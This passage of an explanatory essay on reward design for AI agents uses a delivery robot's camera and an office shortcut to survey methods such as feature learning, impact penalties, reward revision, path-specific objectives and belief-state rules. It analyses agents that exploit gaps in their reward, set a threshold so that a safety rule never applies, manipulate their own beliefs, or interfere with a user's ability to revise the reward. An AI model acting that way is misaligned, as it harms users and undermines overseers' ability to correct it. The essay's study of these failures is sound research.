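Some users who know about the camera may still want the robot to disregard it. Their reasons concern the loss of 1 from lost information. These reasons support ordering the robot to keep to the hall, but not having it decide for itself to ignore occupancy and follow the written reward, because that robot takes the shortcut every time and is worth 1.5.

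Predictability is one such reason. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) distinguishes explicability (how well a robot's behaviour matches what people expect) from predictability (how well they can foresee the rest of its plan). The behaviour is explicable to a user who knows the rule "hall if occupied, shortcut if empty", because either route will seem reasonable. But a user at the other end of the building cannot see the office, so they cannot predict which route the robot will take. A robot that always uses the hall takes 5 minutes every trip, while the sighted robot sometimes takes 5 and sometimes 3. If this uncertainty lowers the user's reward by more than 1 per trip, always taking the hall becomes the best of the four policies. A loss that large would be plausible in a hospital where staff have to keep the robot's path clear, but less so if nobody is waiting for the parcel.

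The office workers have their own reason to prefer a blind robot, which is privacy. When the robot follows the sighted rule with a perfect camera, anyone who watches the hall can tell whether the office is occupied. A thief could learn from the robot's route when everyone has gone home. A blind robot's route reveals nothing about occupancy, even to someone who knows exactly how the robot works. The workers' objection counts in the calculation only as far as the user cares about it, which is a weakness of judging every policy by one person's preferences. Ignoring the camera when choosing routes also protects the workers only partly, because the camera may still be recording, and workers who object to that need someone to remove it.

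The user may also distrust the robot's judgement. Suppose the user thinks that, with probability m, a robot with permission to use its camera will pursue the written reward, which is worth 1.5, and that otherwise it will follow the sighted rule correctly, which is worth 6. Permission is then worth 6 − 4.5m, and the user should withhold it if m is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Doubts about the camera can also justify withholding permission, since even a robot that tries to follow the sighted rule needs a camera that is right at least 82 per cent of the time to do better than the hall. The user can reduce either doubt by comparing a few weeks of the robot's routes with a record of when the office was in use. It is feasible to check a single rule about one room, but not everything a robot might do with its sensors, so distrust justifies a narrow permission more often than it justifies none.

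## Whether a better reward can solve the problem

A user who knows about both the interruptions and the camera can rewrite the reward instead of giving orders about routes. Suppose the user in case B adds a penalty of c for each interruption. When the office is occupied, the shortcut scores 8 − c and the hall scores 5, so a robot with a perfect camera takes the hall once c exceeds 3. It still uses the shortcut when the office is empty, as the user wants. A blind robot can only compare averages, and its average for the shortcut is 7.5 − c/2, so it switches to the hall only once c exceeds 5.

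| Penalty c | Sighted robot | Worth to the user | Blind robot | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always the shortcut | 1.5 | Always the shortcut | 1.5 |
| 4 | Shortcut only when empty | 6 | Always the shortcut | 1.5 |
| 6 or more | Shortcut only when empty | 6 | Always the hall | 5 |

A reward with a penalty of 4 works for the sighted robot but not for the blind one. If the camera is right with probability p, the robot takes the hall after a reading of "occupied" only if the penalty c exceeds 1 + 2/p. This threshold is 3.2 for a camera that is right 90 per cent of the time and 4.3 for one that is right 60 per cent. A penalty of 4 would therefore stop working if dirt on the lens reduced the camera's accuracy to below two-thirds and the robot took this into account.

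The blind robot sometimes needs a smaller penalty than the sighted one. In case A it keeps to the hall with no penalty, while the sighted robot needs a penalty above 3. The exact penalty, 12, would be right for any camera, because the robot would then maximise the user's full preferences with whatever information it had. But few users could state that number with confidence, and a designer who can only approximate it has to know what the agent can sense.

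*RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, defines a good reward in a way that fits this conclusion. It takes the policy that a particular learning algorithm produces from the reward in a particular environment, and scores that policy against the user's instruction. By that standard, a reward with a penalty of 4 is good for one robot and bad for the other. A user who is wrong about the camera will therefore misjudge the reward. For example, someone who thinks the robot is blind would reject a penalty of 4 that in fact works. This is a milder version of Mechergui and Sreedharan's two-switch example, in which the user rejects every reward that works.

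### Adding the missing feature

A user can set a penalty only if the reward has a term for interruptions. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) describes how a person can teach a robot a new feature by moving it. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a cup, and its reward has no term for distance from a laptop. The person places the arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable. This recorded movement is called a feature trace. The main assumption is that the feature never increases during the trace, so φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever state i comes before state j. A trace of 20 states therefore supplies 190 ordered pairs without the person having to assign any numerical values. The robot learns φ from these comparisons, then uses demonstrations or corrections to learn how much the feature matters.

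In experiments with a robot arm, the learned features came close to the true ones. The resulting rewards usually generalised better than rewards that a neural network learned directly from raw data, although the advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. A person still has to watch a bad trip, object to it and know what is missing. The robot can detect that its features do not explain the correction, but it then asks the person to demonstrate the new feature.

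In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues describe a robot that can identify the neglected feature, as long as the feature is on its list. Their method relies on a feature varying less between demonstrations when the person controlled it. To decide which feature to ask about, the robot compares how much each one varies with how much it varies in simulated demonstrations that either optimise the feature or ignore it.

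In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, new demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot had named the feature. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, the average change was +0.021 with the explanation, −0.018 with no guidance and −0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. The gain was small, and the learning method assumed attention to the named feature only for people who heard the explanation, so the groups differed in more than what people heard. Still, watching the robot did not help, which is a concern for any approach that relies on users to diagnose a fault from behaviour.

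In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replace the new demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person taught well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the questions that should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations, this recovered 13 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions. In a second 12-person study, the corrected starting point and an explanation of what to look at each improved the learned reward, and the two together worked better than either alone.

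Directing people's attention also had a drawback in the simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature and people judged only that feature, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse. Their answers showed how they felt about the feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. For the delivery robot, asking "Do you mind interruptions?" would reveal that c is positive, but the robot needs to know whether c exceeds 3 or 5. A better question is "Would you accept an interruption to save five minutes?" A user who says no has a penalty above 5, which works for both robots.

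Participants in both studies were told all four aims of the task in advance, including keeping the cup away from the laptop and from people. The results therefore show that a robot can redirect attention to a feature a person knows about but handled badly, but not that it can help someone who never thought of the feature.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start earlier, with the user's aims. The designer lists the aims of a task and repeatedly asks why each one matters. This might show, for instance, that avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways to save time. The designer then finds measurable variables that stand for the basic aims, draws a diagram of how the variables cause one another, and selects the cheapest set that covers them all. A variable is covered if the designer selects it, or if it has causes in the diagram and they are all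 covered. Finally, the user compares imaginary outcomes, and each answer rules out a large part of the remaining range of weights.

If the agent cannot observe a variable during training, Shi and Knox recommend using one of its causes instead. For example, a delivery robot with a clock but no camera could use the time of day in place of whether the office is occupied. Suppose the office is occupied 90 per cent of the time during working hours and 10 per cent of the time outside them, and half the trips fall in each period. If the user adds a penalty of 3 for entering the office during working hours, the robot takes the hall in those hours and the shortcut otherwise. The robot is then worth 5.45 to the user, compared with 5 if it always takes the hall. It will still interrupt people who work late, because the time of day does not fully determine whether the office is occupied.

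Asking "why?" may remind a user of an aim they left out, but the method doesn't guarantee this. The paper describes the procedure and its mathematics but doesn't test it on users.

### Suggestions from a language model

A language model can propose features that the user has not mentioned. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat system that does this in four steps:

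1. The user names a value, such as respect. The system groups more than 1,000 recordings of an agent by similarity and shows the user a typical one from each group. The user says whether the agent behaved respectfully, and why.
2. The language model GPT-4 Turbo guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider. If the user judges by whether the agent stays on its own land, the model might ask about stealing apples or picking up litter.
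3. The user accepts or rejects the suggestions and may judge the recordings again. The system then asks about new recordings where it is least certain of the user's verdict.
4. A language model uses the whole conversation to judge further behaviour, and its verdicts serve as the reward.

In the first study, 21 people taught the system what respect meant for an agent in a simulated orchard, which took about 16 minutes on average. They used 12 different features between them, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The system then predicted each person's judgements with 68 per cent balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50. A simpler version that used only the answers people gave before the suggestions scored 59. In the second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The full system scored 65 per cent and the simpler version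 53. An ordinary neural network trained on 30 labelled cases from each person scored higher, at 79 per cent.

The full system had more answers to work from than the simpler version, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gain. Interviews provide more direct evidence about overlooked features. Some participants said the suggestions led them to consider new aspects of respect, while others kept their original view. Blair and colleagues did not train an agent on the resulting rewards, and an accuracy of 68 per cent leaves many mistakes that an agent could exploit.

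This approach does not require the user to know about the feature beforehand, but the language model has to identify it. A model given only recordings of a robot moving through a building might never mention a heat camera. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) reduces that risk by giving the language models a description, in code, of everything the agent observes. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they discuss what people might want, work out which aims the agent's observations can measure, and write a reward function for each. The description would include the heat camera, which could prompt the models to discuss its possible uses.

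However, concentrating on measurable aims could cause trouble in case B. A blind robot cannot measure interruptions, so the models might leave them out, even though the blind robot needs a larger penalty than the sighted one. The stakeholder is also a language model, so its aims are a guess about what people want until a real user confirms them.

### Leaving alone what the reward does not mention

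An agent might protect unnamed features by changing as little as possible outside its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the ideal case, in which the agent keeps every feature that the reward omits exactly at its starting value. If the reward ranks the remaining states as the user would with those features fixed, every gain in reward is an equal gain for the user, because nothing that the reward omits can change.

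Their content recommender shows how much this can help. Suppose advertising revenue starts at 1, engagement quality at 3, and content diversity and community well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The agent is rewarded only for revenue and quality. If it leaves diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and quality to about 3.7 each under the same resource limit as before, for a total of 19.5. The earlier total without this restriction was 14.1, and the best possible total was 20.

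Actual proposals approximate this by penalising change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one by Armstrong and Levinstein, which penalises an agent for making the world differ from how it would have been without the agent. They think it is difficult to limit an agent's effect on a large and unknown set of attributes. The penalty must also be large enough. A penalty for each person the robot disturbs would have to exceed 3 for a sighted robot in case B and 5 for a blind one.

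The idea has the same gap as asking permission to change things, because the delivery robot exploits occupancy without changing it. To close the gap, the penalty would have to cover the workers' concentration, which the robot may have no way to represent. The penalty would discourage the robot with a loudspeaker from summoning someone to open the door, since that changes who is in the office. Such a penalty can protect a feature the user doesn't know about, but only if the agent's description of the world includes that feature.

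### Revising the reward as the agent acts

The user can keep correcting the reward instead of getting it right at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the user checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the reward, replaces it or switches the agent off.

Revising the reward guarantees nothing by itself, because between two checks the agent could raise a rewarded attribute slightly while destroying a huge amount of an unmentioned one. A user who wants protection against the worst case should therefore switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a rewarded one.

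The user should then reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of shared resources. For small changes, an efficient agent moves resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more, so a higher reward means higher utility. Larger changes can reverse the order of the sensitivities, so this guarantee requires the agent to act slowly enough for the user to check and revise the reward before that happens. The guarantee no longer holds when more attributes tie for the highest sensitivity than the reward can include.

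Combining revision with restraint removes this last limit. Each new reward mentions the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, provided utility is concave and the cost function convex. In the recommender example, sensitivity is highest for the attribute with the lowest value, and four rewards are enough:

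| Attributes in the reward | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Quality and well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue and quality | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No reward in the table mentions more than two of the four attributes. But to choose each pair, the designers have to know how much all four matter at that moment, so someone who had never thought of community well-being could not follow the procedure. The model limits how many attributes a user can write into a reward, but it doesn't limit how many the user is aware of.

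Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also compare rewards with incomplete contracts, and revising a reward resembles renegotiating a contract. Unlike a supplier, who would not send rotten peas while waiting for better terms, a robot that maximises the written reward exploits a gap until the user closes it. Revision also fails if the agent can prevent it, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the agent must not interfere with the user's ability to change the reward.

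The delay can cause large losses. Suppose the user of case B learns about interruptions only from complaints, and one interrupted person in ten complains. The robot interrupts someone on half of its trips, so the first complaint arrives after 20 trips on average. Each trip is worth 4.5 less to the user than under the best policy, for a total loss of 90. However, the user only needed to hear about the problem and understand its cause, without having foreseen it.

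### Removing the incentive to use a variable

Some features are hard to reward because nobody can say, or ought to say, which of their values are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give people's political beliefs as an example. They call a part of the world delicate if it is easy to damage on purpose and hard to specify a reward for. Their method removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part, so the designer doesn't have to specify what state it should be in.

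To evaluate an action, the agent predicts its results as usual, except that for the delicate variable it uses the values that would have followed from some default action. The calculation therefore excludes any reward the agent could gain by changing that variable. The designer can estimate the default values by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the variable normally changes, or assuming it keeps its present value.

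Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates the short path as though the person were still there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

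That last response has a serious limitation for the problem of ignored features. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an incentive to observe a variable from an incentive to control it, and path-specific objectives remove only the incentive to control. If the user of the delivery robot declares occupancy delicate, the robot has no reason to summon people with a loudspeaker. But the robot does not cause people to be in the office on an ordinary working day, so it still uses the camera to time its shortcuts. In case A it remains worth 0.5.

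Declaring a different variable delicate works better in case A. Suppose people hold the door open only because they see the robot coming, and the user declares whether they hold it delicate. If the default action is to take the hall, nobody holds the door. The robot then expects the shortcut to take 9 minutes even when people are in the office, so it takes the hall. In case B, however, the robot can push the door open by itself in 3 minutes. The shortcut is then worth 7 even without help, so the robot goes through the occupied office. The method does not prevent the interruption in case B because it is only a side effect there, not a means of saving time as in case A.

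Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is safe only for stable variables, meaning those that an agent is unlikely to damage if it has no incentive to influence them. They tested it on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Declaring the users' preferences delicate slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

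The method also requires predictions about what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot settle these predictions when the agent acts over several steps, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Someone also has to know that the delicate variable exists and identify it as delicate, though the user does not have to rank its values.

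### Rules about what the agent believes

A user may find it easier to write a rule for the agent than to put a number on an interruption. *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) presents a way for users to write rules that refer to the agent's own probabilities. For example, a rule could tell the delivery robot to take the hall if the probability that the office is occupied is above Θ, and to take the shortcut otherwise. The user doesn't set Θ, and the agent chooses the value that gets it to its goal fastest on average.

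The threshold Θ could be any number, but only finitely many values need checking. Over a limited number of steps, the robot can arrive at only finitely many probabilities, and changing Θ affects its behaviour only when Θ passes one of them. Bramblett and Srivastava prove that the expected time is therefore constant within each of a finite number of regions of Θ values. Their algorithm tries values, identifies the regions and searches for the best one.

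In case B, the robot with a camera that is right 90 per cent of the time can only ever assign occupancy a probability of 0.9 or 0.1:

| Threshold Θ | What the robot does | Expected travel time | Expected worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Always the hall | 5 minutes | 5 |
| From 0.1 to just below 0.9 | Hall when the camera shows people | 3.95 minutes | 5.45 |
| 0.9 or above | Always the shortcut | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 |

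An agent that chooses Θ to save time picks the last row. It obeys the rule, but sets the threshold so high that the rule never applies. This problem is less severe in most of Bramblett and Srivastava's own tests, where an unsafe action can wreck the robot and keep it from its goal, so speed and safety favour similar thresholds. If the agent's goal ignores a feature, the user has to limit the threshold.

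As shown earlier, the shortcut is worth taking only if the office is empty with probability above 9/11. The robot should therefore take the hall when it puts the probability of occupancy above 2/11, or about 0.18, so the right limit Θ is 2/11. With this limit, a robot with a perfect camera takes the shortcut only when the office is empty. A blind robot takes the hall, because it puts the probability of occupancy at one half. A robot whose camera is right 75 per cent of the time also always takes the hall, which is the best it can do for the user. The limit suits all three robots, unlike a penalty of 4. It also covers correlates of occupancy, such as the light under the door, as long as the robot's probabilities are accurate.

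Bramblett and Srivastava warn against putting beliefs into the reward, because the agent could then earn more by manipulating what it believes. A robot that lost points for believing the office was occupied could gain by covering its camera. If the robot covers its camera under the rule with Θ fixed at 2/11, its belief that the office is occupied stays at one half and it goes to the hall.

They tested the method on four simulated problems, including changing lanes in traffic and sampling rocks with a fragile robot. With optimised thresholds, the agent reached its goal more than 95 per cent of the time on three problems, and did much better on most of them than with random thresholds. Every policy in the comparison obeyed the rules, so the results show the value of choosing thresholds well, but not whether ordinary users can write suitable rules. To write a rule about occupancy, the user has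 to know that occupancy matters and that the robot can estimate it.

### Checking a reward before use

Developers usually check a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs no training. A person ranks several examples of behaviour, and the designer compares this ranking with the one implied by the reward. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, is

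(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The person can rank gambles as well as single events. In one example, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would prefer to stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

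Gambles also matter for the delivery robot. If the user in case B ranks the four policies, the original reward agrees with the user on two pairs and disagrees on four, for a coefficient of −0.33. A penalty of 4 raises the coefficient to 0.67, and a penalty of 6 raises it to 1. With the penalty at 4, the only pair out of order is "always the shortcut" and "always the hall", the two policies a blind robot has to choose between. If the user compared only single trips (hall against shortcut with the office occupied, then with it empty), a penalty of 4 would score 1, and the check would approve a reward that fails for the blind robot.

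Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. In each round, participants saw two rewards for a simulated animal that needs food and water, and had to choose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recordings. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. Seeing the coefficient also reduced the workload they reported from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale.

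The test's design favoured the measure. The "expert" ranking came from the score that the researchers later used to judge the agents, so it contained none of the mistakes a real expert might make. Participants chose between finished rewards rather than writing one, and the comparison left out the time an expert would need to rank the recordings.

Muslimani and colleagues also warn that the examples must be varied, because a reward may be wrong about situations the examples don't show. Users can rank behaviour that involves a feature without naming the feature, so the check is useful for someone who has forgotten about interruptions but would recognise one. The recordings must show the interruptions, though, because recordings that showed only travel times could mislead users as the log of travel times did in the earlier example.
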